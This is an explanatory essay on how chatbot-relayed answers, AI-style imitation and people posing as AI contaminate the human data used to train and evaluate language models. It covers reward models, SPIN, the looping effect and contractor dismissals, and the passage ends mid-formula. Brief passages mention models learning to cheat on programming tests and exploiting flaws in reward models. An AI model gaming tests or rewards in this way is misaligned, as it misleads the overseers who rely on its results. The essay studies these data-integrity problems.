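# When people act like AI or on its instructions, and what that does to the data used to oversee models

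## How people's text and judgements are used to train and check AI models

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them on text that people wrote, then adjust them using answers and ratings that people supply, often for pay. Developers and outside researchers also use data from people to check the finished models, for example by comparing a model's test score with a person's or working out whether a person or a machine wrote a web page.

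All of this assumes that data under a person's name reflects what that person wrote or thought. That assumption has become less reliable since OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. People paste chatbot answers into paid writing tasks, accept labels that a model proposed, pick up words that chatbots use often, and occasionally pretend to be an AI. How much harm this does depends a good deal on which stage of training uses the affected data.

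### From web text to a chatbot

Training begins with a web corpus, a large collection of text from the internet. The model predicts the next token (often a word or part of a word), and the developer compares the prediction with the token that actually follows, adjusts the model slightly and repeats this across the corpus. The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to John McCain, internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

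Developers then train the model to answer questions using demonstrations, which are example answers that a person writes for the model to imitate. The model still learns by predicting the next word, but now on questions paired with good answers. Demonstrations also give the model a persona, a consistent character that it presents in text, in this case a helpful assistant. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 examples, most of them written by people, for InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose three-stage training method became standard.

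A demonstration shows the model one acceptable answer, but not which of two acceptable answers people prefer or what to avoid. For that, developers collect preference labels, which record which of two model answers a person judged better. An annotator (anyone a developer pays or asks to write, label or rate data) reads a prompt and two answers and marks a choice, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers usually reduce this rating to A or B before training. Both answers may be wrong, in which case the label records only that the annotator judged one less bad. Human feedback data consists of people's demonstrations, ratings and comparisons.

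People cannot rate every answer that a model produces during training, so developers train a second model to predict their choices. This is the reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The usual link between those numbers and human choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance that people prefer A. If A's score is 0.2 higher, the chance is about 55%, and if it is 2 higher, about 88%. Only the gap counts, so adding ten to both scores changes nothing. To fit the reward model, the developer minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the labels. When A leads by 0.2, the penalty is 0.60 if the annotator chose A and 0.80 if the annotator chose B, and a label for B shifts the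 scores towards B more than a label for A shifts them towards A.

In the last stage, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward is only a proxy for what people want and optimising hard for it tends to exploit its flaws. Lambert mentions that annotators tend to favour long answers and answers that agree with them. Both biases can pass through the reward model into the finished chatbot.

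Mistaken labels also affect the trained model, and the kind of mistake matters at least as much as the number. The standard setup treats each label as a draw from the preferences of the whole population. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, argue that the field has mostly adopted this assumption without noticing. In their more realistic model of annotation, an annotator pays attention to some pairs of responses and chooses at random on the rest.

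They cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets. In the pair above, 55% of people prefer A. If a fifth of the labels are coin flips, A's share falls to 54%, and the reward model still ranks A first. If that fifth instead comes from annotators who asked a chatbot that always picks B, A's share falls to 44% and the ranking reverses, because those labels all favor the same answer instead of splitting evenly between the two.

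This kind of error would also be hard to catch. Liu and colleagues point out that preferences have no true label to check against, because people legitimately differ. The finished model's performance is little help, because it is available only late and reflects every annotator's work combined. Liu and colleagues propose checking whether annotators are consistent with themselves, instead of comparing them with an expert. That should expose someone who answers at random, but it would probably miss someone who asks the same chatbot about every pair.

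Developers now rely on people for less of this work than OpenAI did in 2022. Tülu 3, an open model with a fully published training recipe, learned from about a million example answers, most of them written by other models. For mathematics and similar subjects, developers can often reward a model for verifiably correct answers without using a reward model. Lambert says synthetic data has largely replaced human-written data for demonstrations, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. The evidence is more mixed for preference data. Academic studies find that model-made labels do about as well as human ones, yet the leading companies still guard their human labels as a competitive advantage. People still write the benchmarks and decide which answers are correct.

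A person copying a machine can therefore do damage in fewer places than before, but in most of those that remain, developers pay for a human because they want something a model does not supply. A small contract for preference data can cost around $500,000, and a company that receives a chatbot's opinions for that money could have got them from the chatbot for far less.

### Why it matters who produced a text

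Filtering a web corpus is one job that depends on knowing where text came from. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's tests of those models, lists the training data as public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Anthropic removes duplicates and uses classifiers to clean the data. The models' knowledge runs to June 2026, so the corpus can include about three and a half years of web pages published after ChatGPT's release. A developer knows which synthetic data it added on purpose, but it has no record of whether a model wrote a stranger's blog post.

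The best-known worry is model collapse, in which repeated training on a model's own output narrows the range of the data until rare facts and styles fade and small mistakes grow. Lambert thinks the strong version of this worry does not apply to current training, because developers filter for quality, remove duplicates, use output from several different models and mix in human text. Most of these measures work regardless of who wrote the text, but to mix in human text, developers have to be able to find it.

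Human baselines raise a different difficulty. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic compared the model with 57 skilled people on a task that involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences and designing new ones, as an early indicator of whether a model could help to design dangerous biology. It set one threshold at the 75th percentile of the human scores and a second at the best human score. If participants in a test like this quietly used a good chatbot, the human scores would probably rise and the thresholds would rise with them. A model would then have to be more capable before it set off any alarm, which is the wrong direction for a safety test to err in. (Whether any of these 57 did so is another matter.)

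Anthropic's tests include a search for concerning or surprising behaviour "at the model's own initiative". Such a finding is useful only if the model really did act on its own initiative. Testers inside a company can check this because they have the prompts and logs. An observer on the open web sees only a post under an AI's name and has to guess whether the AI wrote it unprompted, wrote it on its owner's orders, or had nothing to do with it.

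### Hacking's looping effect

In these examples the data is wrong about people, or about models, at one moment. People may also change because others have started sorting text into "human" and "AI". The philosopher Ian Hacking, who studied this sort of change for decades in medicine and the social sciences, called it the looping effect. A classification changes the people it classifies, so the classification must then change too. In *Kinds of People* (2006), Hacking described such people as "moving targets".

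His first example was multiple personality. Around 1970 a few sensational cases appeared, and a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it. More and more unhappy people then showed the symptoms, at first the ones their doctors expected. Early patients had two or three personalities, but within a decade the mean was 17. Psychiatrists came to treat the larger number as a standard symptom, and therapists began to draw out more personalities as part of the treatment. Psychiatrists settled on repressed childhood sexual abuse as the cause, and patients who knew the theory recovered memories that fit it.

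In time, multiple personality became a way to live. Hacking wrote in 1986 that there could never be "split bars" like gay bars, but in 1991 he went to one. Psychiatrists later renamed the condition dissociative identity disorder and stopped expecting patients to have several wholly distinct personalities, and patients stopped arriving with them.

Hacking added that a name does not have this effect on its own. The people the label described learned about it, and what it meant, through clinics, training weekends, television talk shows and a body of supposed facts about the condition.

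*Interactive Kinds* (Khalidi, 2009) splits the process into two arcs. In the first, people change because of the label and how others treat them under it. In the second, those changes force the classifiers to revise the label or their beliefs about it. Hacking thought that only human categories loop like this. Khalidi disagrees, and his best example is the dog. People selected and bred the tamer wolves, which produced a new kind of animal that needed new names, even ones as specific as "golden retriever". He also discusses examples from earlier critics. James Bogen argued that classing marijuana as a dangerous drug changed how growers cultivate it, which changed the plant. Mary Douglas used the example of microbes, which mutate under our attempts to kill them.

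Hacking replied that, with the tuberculosis bacillus, "it is the vaccine that kills, not our words". He also argued that microbes are not aware of what people do to them, and that any feedback through breeding takes many generations. Khalidi answers that a psychiatric label also works only through what people do with it, that some of the patients Hacking discusses did not explicitly understand their diagnosis, and that slow feedback changes a category as surely as fast feedback does.

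Khalidi's argument seems the stronger of the two, and it applies to language models. A developer who learns that readers mock a certain word as typical of AI can train the next model to use it less. The label has then changed how AI writes, even if the model isn't aware of anything. Beyer (2025), in *Social Construction in the Age of AI*, goes further and argues that language models take part in loops directly, both classifying and being classified. This argument is based on how the models behave and doesn't claim that they are conscious. The cases that follow don't require this stronger view.

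Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, raises an objection that matters more in practice. He accepts that people nearly always react to being classified, but denies that the classification must therefore change. Someone diagnosed with depression will feel and act differently afterwards, yet persistent sadness may remain a good criterion for depression. A loop requires a significant number of people to change in the same way, and by enough that the old criteria no longer fit. Tsou thinks this happens much less often than Hacking implied, and that one has to check case by case.

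### Loops, imitation and contamination

Tsou's condition applies well to the label "written by AI". Suppose readers come to treat a word as a sign of a chatbot, as many did with "delve", and writers who hear of this stop using it. That is only a reaction, but it becomes a loop if so many writers drop the word that AI-text detectors (programs or trained readers that judge whether a person or a model wrote a text) have to look for other signs.

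A person who reads chatbot prose every day may start to write like it, whether or not anyone sorts text by origin. The resulting text is still the person's own work, however much it sounds like a machine's.

In plain contamination, the dataset mislabels where a text came from. When a contractor submits a relayed answer, meaning one that a chatbot produced and the contractor passes off as their own, the developer records model text as human text. The contractor has not necessarily changed, and may write exactly as before outside work.

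Contamination, imitation and loops overlap. Imitation and loops can both spoil a detector, and the same person may paste in a chatbot's answer one day and edit "delve" out of an essay the next. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Better records of who produced what would, in principle, remove contamination, but they wouldn't help with imitation, because they would correctly show that a person wrote the text. Even a better detector may help against a loop only for a while, because writers can learn what it looks for and change that too.

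The documented cases show people coming to resemble AI, or standing in for it, in seven ways:

- writing its part, when a developer pays them to compose the assistant's lines
- relaying its answers as their own
- accepting its suggestions, when they label data and a model has already proposed the label
- acting on its advice, and sometimes rating that advice afterwards
- absorbing its style
- avoiding its style, so that nobody takes them for a machine
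- posing as it

Of these, avoiding the style is the clearest reaction to a label. Posing as an AI may also be a reaction to one, since people who do it must rely on some idea of how an AI is supposed to sound.

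## People who write the assistant's lines in training data

People were writing lines for computer assistants well before language models could hold a conversation. Early training data contains apologies, offers of further help and warnings that the assistant may be wrong because people typed them while playing the assistant.

### Early scripts for an assistant

In a Wizard of Oz study, a person talks to what looks like an automated system while someone out of sight supplies its replies. Google researchers used this method to collect practice conversations for voice assistants. *Taskmaster-1* (Byrne, Krishnamoorthi et al., 2019) describes 13,215 conversations about six errands: ordering pizza, ordering coffee, booking a car repair, hiring a ride, buying cinema tickets and reserving a table.

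In 5,507 of these, trained agents played the assistant. They typed their replies, and software read them aloud to a worker from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The worker's instructions said to expect a digital assistant, though Byrne and colleagues admit that some workers may have guessed otherwise because the assistant understood them so well. For cinema tickets, the agent had to settle the film, city, cinema, time and number of people, confirm the price, and finish by announcing that the tickets were on their way to the user's phone. (Presumably nobody bought a ticket.)

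A single worker wrote both sides of each of the other 7,708 conversations, which cost much less. Each side needed at least ten turns. One worker had the assistant report that two showings of *Shazam!* had sold out, apologise, and then offer to try another cinema.

Byrne and colleagues asked people to act as a better assistant than anyone could buy in 2019, when commercial products still ran largely on hand-written rules. They chose this over recordings of existing assistants, which would have passed their limitations on to a new system, and over ordinary human conversation, which has habits of turn-taking and misunderstanding that don't suit a machine.

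By 2020 some users had found an easier way to get an assistant: they wrote the opening of a transcript and let a base model continue it. A comment in the MetaFilter thread *The holy founding text of The Church of the Next Word* explains how to do this in AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on OpenAI's models. The player imagines that the conversation already exists online, writes the introduction that would likely appear above it, and adds the first few lines for both speakers.

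Anthropic used a much longer script of this kind for the assistant described in its 2021 paper *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. The GitHub user jareddk posted the text as *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models* (HHH stands for helpful, honest and harmless). It runs to about 4,600 words, with a short description of a polite, honest and "humble-but-knowledgeable" AI followed by fourteen invented conversations. Whoever wrote them, presumably Anthropic's own staff, had to decide how an AI would express doubt. In one conversation, the user asks about Bangladesh's election of June 1996. The assistant recommends Google or Wikipedia because its memory is "a bit hazy". When the user says they have no internet access, it gives a result from memory and asks them to double-check it. The writer could have looked up the answer in a minute,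 so the hazy memory is a trait of the invented assistant.

When a base model is prompted with a script like this, it answers new questions in the same manner, with no further training. Anthropic also asked crowd workers to chat with its AI and pick the more helpful and honest of two answers, so these workers influenced the assistant without writing any of its lines.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how 40 contractors, hired by OpenAI after a screening test, wrote example answers to train InstructGPT. The answers covered 12,725 training prompts. Contractors had also written 11,295 of those prompts, because few people were sending instructions to GPT-3 at the time. The number of contractor-written prompts somewhat overstates their variety, since OpenAI often built several training examples from one contractor's instruction.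 Half of the answers to these prompts were 18 tokens or fewer, which is about a sentence.

OpenAI asked contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when collecting the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. It told evaluators to decide borderline cases by imagining which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the result reflects the preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and OpenAI's own researchers, rather than "human values" in general.

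That small group of contractors helped produce a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT whose answers evaluators preferred to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI also trained the model on rankings of its answers, so the improvement didn't come from the contractors' demonstrations alone. The contractors did their work before ChatGPT existed, so none of them could have copied from it.

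### OpenAssistant's rules

The OpenAssistant project set out to build an open counterpart to the data behind ChatGPT, just as ChatGPT became popular. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports 161,443 messages from more than 13,500 volunteers, including 69,614 assistant replies. The corpus also includes 8,576 messages that the project marks as synthetic. Even if all of those are assistant replies, volunteers submitted at least 61,038 replies in the assistant's name.

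They had detailed guidelines for doing so. Among other things, a volunteer playing the assistant had to:

- keep a consistent style and tone, with no typos or grammatical errors
- leave out anything the assistant could not know, such as the current weather
- answer a request for the assistant's opinion with at least two common views, and present neither as its own
- explain, if the user insisted, that the assistant has no personal opinions by default
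- warn users, on subjects such as medicine or law, that a language model can get things wrong
- not paste text from other sources, including ChatGPT, "without editing"

A volunteer who could see rain through the window therefore had to write as if they couldn't know the weather, and one with firm political views had to deny having any.

Other volunteers then rated and ranked the replies. They too had to set aside their personal beliefs and judge mainly by how well a reply followed the guidelines, so these preference labels partly record how well someone stayed in character. Kilcher and colleagues used the rankings to train reward models, but reinforcement learning against those models improved results less uniformly than OpenAI had reported. Kilcher and colleagues think this may be because their volunteers had ranked human replies, whereas OpenAI's contractors ranked a model's.

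The rule about ChatGPT did not strictly forbid volunteers from submitting a ChatGPT answer they had edited. Moderators banned people they caught posting ChatGPT's answers and deleted their contributions. The project also searched for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model" and removed the messages that contained them. But the guidelines required volunteers to warn users that the assistant was a language model, so a conscientious volunteer could easily have written the warning in nearly those words and had the message removed.

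The website may also have encouraged shortcuts. Assistant replies took more effort than questions and earned more points on a public leaderboard. A progress bar under the text box also rewarded longer messages, even though the guidelines asked for concise ones. Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't have removed all of ChatGPT's text, and they don't estimate how much remains. Unlike the paid workers who break similar rules, the volunteers weren't working for wages.

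At the next stage, the project used ChatGPT's text on purpose. Kilcher and colleagues trained one model on 29,899 OpenAssistant examples, several other datasets, and 16,963 examples from Vicuna, in which people wrote the questions and ChatGPT wrote the answers. On a set of OpenAI tests, this model scored higher than one trained only on the top-ranked OpenAssistant conversations (0.44 against 0.26), but it scored lower in a rating judged by language models (1053 against 1192). The two mixtures differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of ChatGPT's text. That text didn't contaminate the data, though, because the records show where each example came from.

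Kilcher and colleagues call the corpus "human-generated", but they describe the 152,867 messages that are not openly synthetic as "human-submitted". The second term is safer because it is true of any reply a person submitted, whether they wrote it from scratch, adapted it from ChatGPT, or pasted it in without getting caught.

Even when a volunteer wrote every word of a reply labeled "human-written", the reply shows little about how that person normally writes or what they believe. This hardly matters for training an assistant, because the developer wants volunteers to write as the assistant would, but it matters a lot to someone who uses the replies as a sample of human writing. An AI-text detector trained on that sample would learn from human examples in which the writer claims to be a language model with no personal opinions. A researcher who wanted to know what people think about a contested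 subject would find them carefully presenting two sides instead of giving their own views.

The resulting models may have kept some of the volunteers' own writing style. Kilcher and colleagues report that users found them less robotic than commercial models, though this evidence is anecdotal.

### A character described before it existed

In *the void* (2025), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that the AI assistant began as an underspecified fictional character. A base model continues a text by inferring what sort of document it is and what sort of speaker is talking. In 2021 there were no examples of a capable AI assistant talking for it to learn from. Anthropic's researchers wanted a stand-in for future AI on which to practise alignment, so they made up a character and had a model play it. They specified its manners and left most of the rest blank. The model had to fill these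 gaps, the "void" of the title, from whatever else people had written about AI, much of it science fiction, and later from text about real chatbots.

The research motive surprised at least one reader. *Signifier flotation devices* (davidyat.es, 2025), a summary of the argument, says its writer had assumed that the chatbot began as a way to sell language models as a service.

The historical part of the argument holds up well, though the date should, if anything, be earlier. In 2019, Google's agents were already playing a better assistant than any that existed, and in 2020 AI Dungeon's players were writing introductions for imaginary AIs. This case differs from Hacking's example, in which the patients existed before psychiatrists diagnosed them, because here the description came first and developers built something to fit it.

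It is harder to tell whether the thin original description still matters. Several AI researchers replied to nostalgebraist on the AI Alignment Forum. Chris Leong pointed out that the void is smaller now that developers write detailed specifications of how a model should behave. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed with most of the essay but thought that later training overwhelms what a model learns from web text about AI. Sam Marks doubted that a better-written character would be enough. If developers accidentally reward a model for cheating on programming tests, it learns to cheat, which conflicts with any description of it as honest. David Krueger thought the void looked like a new name for a familiar problem, in which training underspecifies what the developer wants and the model may learn something else.

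Richard Ngo questioned whether any of this is unique to AI. A child, for example, may want to be polite before knowing what politeness involves, and work it out over time. Kind (2025) makes a similar argument in *Humans Are Voids Too*, using the examples of improvised acting, people who change how they speak between settings, and dissociative identity disorder.

Ngo and Kind are probably right that people also grow into roles that nobody has fully defined. But a person gets hungry, tired and lonely in any role, and these needs limit which characters they can keep up. A base model has no obvious equivalent, so more depends on how the developer defines the role. Leong's point seems the most important for current models, because a developer who dislikes leaving parts of the role undefined can define them. None of the replies tests how much of the 2021 character remains. One test would be to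 take a base model whose web corpus ends before ChatGPT, train it on a modern specification, and compare it with a current assistant.

### Rewarding resemblance to the human answer

In ordinary training on demonstrations, the model learns to reproduce the human answer. Self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, also trains it to move away from its own. Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. They start with a model that has already learned from demonstrations. For each prompt x, this current model, with parameters θₜ, writes an answer y′. The developer pairs it with the demonstration y and trains a new version, with parameters θ, to minimise

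L(θ) = E[ ℓ( λ log(p_θ(y|x) / p_θₜ(y|x)) − λ log(p_θ(y′|x) / p_θₜ(y′|x)) ) ], where ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z))

Here p_θ(y|x) is the probability that the new version assigns to answer y given prompt x, E is the average over prompts and answers, and λ is a positive constant that controls how far the new version moves from the old one. The loss falls when the new version raises the probability of the demonstration by a larger factor than the probability of the old version's own answer. The new version then replaces the old one and writes fresh answers, and the process repeats.

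Since ℓ(z) equals −log σ(z), this is the penalty used to fit a reward model, with λ log(p_θ / p_θₜ) as the reward. But no annotator compares the two answers here, and the demonstration is always labelled as the preferred answer, even if the model's answer is better.

At the start of a round the two versions are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the gradient of the loss is

−(λ/2) × ( E[∇ log p_θ(y|x)] − E[∇ log p_θ(y′|x)] )

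The first average is over demonstrations and the second is over the model's own answers. If the model already writes exactly as the demonstrators do, the two averages cancel. Changing the model can't lower the loss either. When y and y′ come from the same distribution, the quantity inside ℓ averages zero for any θ. Because ℓ is convex, the average loss therefore can't go below ℓ(0) = log 2, which is the unchanged model's loss.

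Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. People write A 70% of the time and the model writes it 40% of the time. If a single number controls the model's preference for A, the first update raises that number in proportion to 0.7 − 0.4. The upward push disappears when the model also writes A 70% of the time.

The formula doesn't require a person to have written y. If the demonstrations came from a chatbot that writes A 90% of the time, the push would be proportional to 0.9 minus the model's current rate, and it would stop when the model reached 90%. If a fifth of the demonstrators had relayed that chatbot's answers and the rest had written their own, the model would settle at 74%. Training would look equally successful in each case, because it measures only the model's remaining distance from whoever or whatever supplied the demonstrations.

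The demonstrations in the original SPIN experiment came from UltraChat200k, a collection of dialogues that OpenAI's ChatGPT models generated, although Chen and colleagues present SPIN as a way to get more out of human-annotated demonstrations. Over several rounds, their seven-billion-parameter model's average score on standard benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The method evidently works, and in this case it worked by making a small model more like ChatGPT.

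Answers relayed from a chatbot might raise a model's scores if the chatbot is better at the task than the demonstrators. Chen and colleagues note that a fixed set of human answers limits what SPIN can achieve, and a stronger chatbot's answers would raise that limit. The developer would be wrong only about what the model had learned to resemble, but that matters if the developer paid people for something the chatbot lacks.

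### What developers have replaced and what they have kept

Lambert reports that models now write most demonstrations. Pairwise comparison like SPIN's is still common, though, in a closely related method called direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Tülu 3 uses this method but selects the chosen answer based on another language model's ratings, so a human-written answer is not automatically preferred.

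Developers have kept the character and now describe it at much greater length. According to the programmer Simon Willison, in late 2025 Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a document that was not in its system prompt (the instructions a developer places before a conversation) and that the model had apparently absorbed in training. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's new constitution*, which it uses to train its models. The constitution gives reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants, whereas an earlier version listed separate principles.

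Outsiders now have fewer chances to slip a chatbot's words into training data than OpenAssistant's volunteers had, except on the hardest reasoning problems. Answers to those problems take a person a long time to write, and anyone with a good chatbot will be tempted to ask it first.

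## Crowd workers and contractors who submit a chatbot's answers as their own

Several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models have lost the work because they used AI to do it. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported this on the news site 404 Media in September 2026, based on internal documents and interviews with three contractors. The contractors spoke anonymously because they weren't allowed to talk to the press. According to one document, these projects can include more than 10,000 contractors.

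### The dismissals among OpenAI's contractors

A week earlier, Cox's *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026) had revealed that hundreds of these contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and criticise the chatbot's answers. Among other things, they check that ChatGPT isn't too sycophantic and doesn't come across as a person. If a contractor pasted a conversation back into ChatGPT and submitted its verdict, the rating would be ChatGPT's own assessment of whether it had flattered the user.

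One document sets rules for reviewers, the contractors who check other contractors' work. Reviewers may not use AI, including Grammarly and machine translation. They also may not use AI-text detectors, on the grounds that detectors are unreliable. Instead, they look for repeated words, heavy use of the em dash and work finished very quickly, and they must judge the overall pattern.

Reviewers must also keep their reasons secret, because a contractor who knows what they look for can hide it. The secrecy is meant to prevent a loop of the kind Hacking described. It probably can't last, since the em dash is already well known as a sign of chatbot text. It is also hard on an honest contractor who uses em dashes and can't answer an accusation without knowing its basis.

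One contractor said that people use AI "all the time" and that it is "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Another admitted using it and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They said they had "needed a little boost" and had felt no joy in the job. Low pay may not be the main reason in cases like this, since International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) mentions rates above $50 an hour on some assignments.

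Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which supplies people for this kind of work. Mercor said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. OpenAI declined to comment, according to Slashdot's post of the same title (2026).

None of this evidence shows how often workers submit a chatbot's answers as their own. That "tons" of people were caught "in a group of thousands" is one worker's impression, and the dismissals include only workers whom reviewers flagged, rightly or wrongly.

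Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who has trained models for various AI companies. Instead of relaying a chatbot's answers, this person either picks between answers at random or deliberately picks the worst one. As the arithmetic below shows, a saboteur can do less damage than a contractor who relays a chatbot's answers, even though sabotage sounds more serious.

### Scale AI's work for Google

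Scale AI, another supplier of annotators, had similar trouble soon after ChatGPT came out. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* (Landymore) describes internal documents, obtained by *Inc.* magazine, about Bulba Experts, a programme in which people with relevant expertise were supposed to help train Google's AI. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with what the documents call spam: "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes".

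Former contractors told *Inc.* that many of the spammers got paid anyway, and that some who were caught came back through a VPN, which hides a user's location. A former manager said nobody checked whether contributors held the degrees clients asked for, and that Scale's allocation team once "dumped 800 spammers" on the manager's team.

Scale's countermeasures were fairly crude. It advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, the kind of detector that OpenAI's reviewers may no longer use. In memos, it also called for rejecting or removing contributors from certain countries, including Kenya and Pakistan. That shuts out honest workers in those countries, and dishonest ones can get around it. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work, including on Scale's own platform, Outlier.

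A Scale spokesperson said the *Inc.* story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had clear safeguards to detect and remove spam before anything reached customers. Both accounts could be true, because the documents describe what contributors submitted, while Scale described what Google received. *Inc.* itself, in a passage quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025), only raises the question of whether unqualified workers had lowered the quality of Google's data. If any bad submissions reached Google, they were more likely to be a chatbot's plausible reasoning than gibberish, which any reader would notice.

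### How common relayed answers are

The best-known estimate dates from June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $1 per summary to condense abstracts from a medical journal into about 100 words. They got 46 usable summaries from 44 workers.

To find out who had written the summaries, the researchers trained a classifier on 320 summaries by ChatGPT and on human summaries of the same abstracts from a 2019 study. The classifier gave 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) a more than 50% chance of being ChatGPT's, and 15 (33%) a chance of at least 98%. The often-quoted range of 33–46% comes from these two figures, but the true uncertainty is wider because the sample was so small. The 95% confidence interval for the lower estimate starts at 20%, and the one for the higher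 estimate ends at 61%.

Veselovsky and colleagues also logged keystrokes. Workers had typed only five summaries entirely in the text box, and the classifier judged all five human. This is weak evidence that the classifier is reliable, because one that wrongly flagged a fifth of human summaries would still get all five right about a third of the time. Its 99% accuracy on summaries it hadn't seen in training is better evidence. Most of the summaries it flagged also shared little wording with the abstract, which supports its judgments because it means workers had pasted in text from somewhere else.

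A follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, repeated the task a few weeks later with 161 workers on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, and estimated language model use at 33–35%. The task was deliberately chosen to be tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so these estimates don't show how often workers relayed chatbot answers on other tasks.

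Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, asked about 800 Prolific users whether they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions, and 34% said they had. Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, adds that about a quarter of participants did so sometimes and fewer than a tenth very often. The most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts.

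The 34% counts people who had ever used a model for this, whereas the summary studies estimate the share of answers in one task, so it doesn't confirm their estimates. People may also under-report their use. In a second experiment on Prolific, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* identified 31 workers whose submissions showed strong signs of chatbot use, and only 11 of them admitted it. Zhang, Xu and Alvero promised participants that an admission wouldn't affect their access to future studies, which should have reduced under-reporting.

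The newest figures come from the researchers who collect the data. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 of them between August 2025 and March 2026, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen answers that they believed a language model had written. Among those with more than five years' experience it was 60%. A researcher who hasn't noticed any may have careful workers or may not have looked. (Nine of the 155 said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.)

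Twenty-five of the 44 excluded the chatbot answers from their datasets, but six kept them with no special treatment. More than a third of the 100 experienced researchers had collected text for training machine learning models, so some chatbot answers have probably gone into training data labeled as human.

All of these studies concern written text. A preference label is a click, so it has no writing style that could reveal a chatbot's involvement, and no study has measured how many preference annotators get their choices from a chatbot.

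### What makes workers less likely to do it

*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* also tested ways to discourage relayed answers. It split 720 workers on the summary task into nine groups, which combined three versions of the instructions with three versions of the page. The instructions didn't mention the issue, asked for a summary "in your own words", or directly asked workers not to use a language model. The page was normal, showed the abstract as an image, or blocked copying and pasting.

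With no restrictions, an estimated 27.6% of crowd workers' answers were written with a chatbot. Directly asking workers not to use one, and showing them the text as an image, reduced the rate to 15.9%. Asking them to use their own words had almost no effect.

These measures have side effects. Blocking paste removes one of the best clues to who used a chatbot, and a ban makes people less willing to admit it afterwards. When the researchers directly asked workers not to use a model, the workers also kept fewer of the abstract's important keywords, which is a rough measure of quality. The image trick has also become less effective, because ChatGPT gained the ability to read images while the article was being written.

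In Zulkey's article, Janet Xu advises writing clearer and shorter questions, because many participants said they turned to AI when the instructions confused them. This is easy to do and has no obvious downside, but it would help less with the contractor who understood the job and found it joyless.

Some answers that a chatbot helped with are also better. The summaries that the classifier attributed to a model kept 40% of the important keywords, compared with 31% for the human ones, but they were also much more alike. Someone who only wants good summaries might accept less variety, but it defeats the purpose of collecting them to study how people differ.

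### What relayed labels do to a reward model

Preference labels are supposed to record how people differ, so relayed answers can do particular damage there. Suppose a share p of people prefer answer A to answer B, and a share e of the labels come from a chatbot that picks A with probability q. The share of all labels that favour A is then

P = (1 − e)p + eq

The reward model has no information about which source each label came from. With enough data, it sets the gap between the two scores to ln(P / (1 − P)), which is the Bradley-Terry formula solved for the gap. The table uses p = 0.55, a close call, and e = 0.33, meaning that a third of the labels come from a different source.

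| Source of the other third of the labels | How often it picks A | Share of all labels for A | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People like the rest | 55% | 55% | 0.20 |
| A chatbot that strongly favours A | 90% | 67% | 0.69 |
| People who choose at random | 50% | 53% | 0.13 |
| Saboteurs who pick the answer they like less | 45% | 52% | 0.07 |
| A chatbot that strongly favours B | 10% | 40% | −0.40 |

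As in the earlier example with a fifth of the labels, random answers leave A ahead and a chatbot that favours B reverses the ranking. Saboteurs also leave A ahead, because people who are nearly evenly split remain so when they reverse their preferences. Even a chatbot that agrees with the majority distorts the result by more than tripling A's lead. Later training would then push the model towards A's qualities much harder than people's mild preference justifies.

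When most people prefer A and the chatbot prefers B, the ranking reverses once e exceeds

(p − 0.5) / (p − q)

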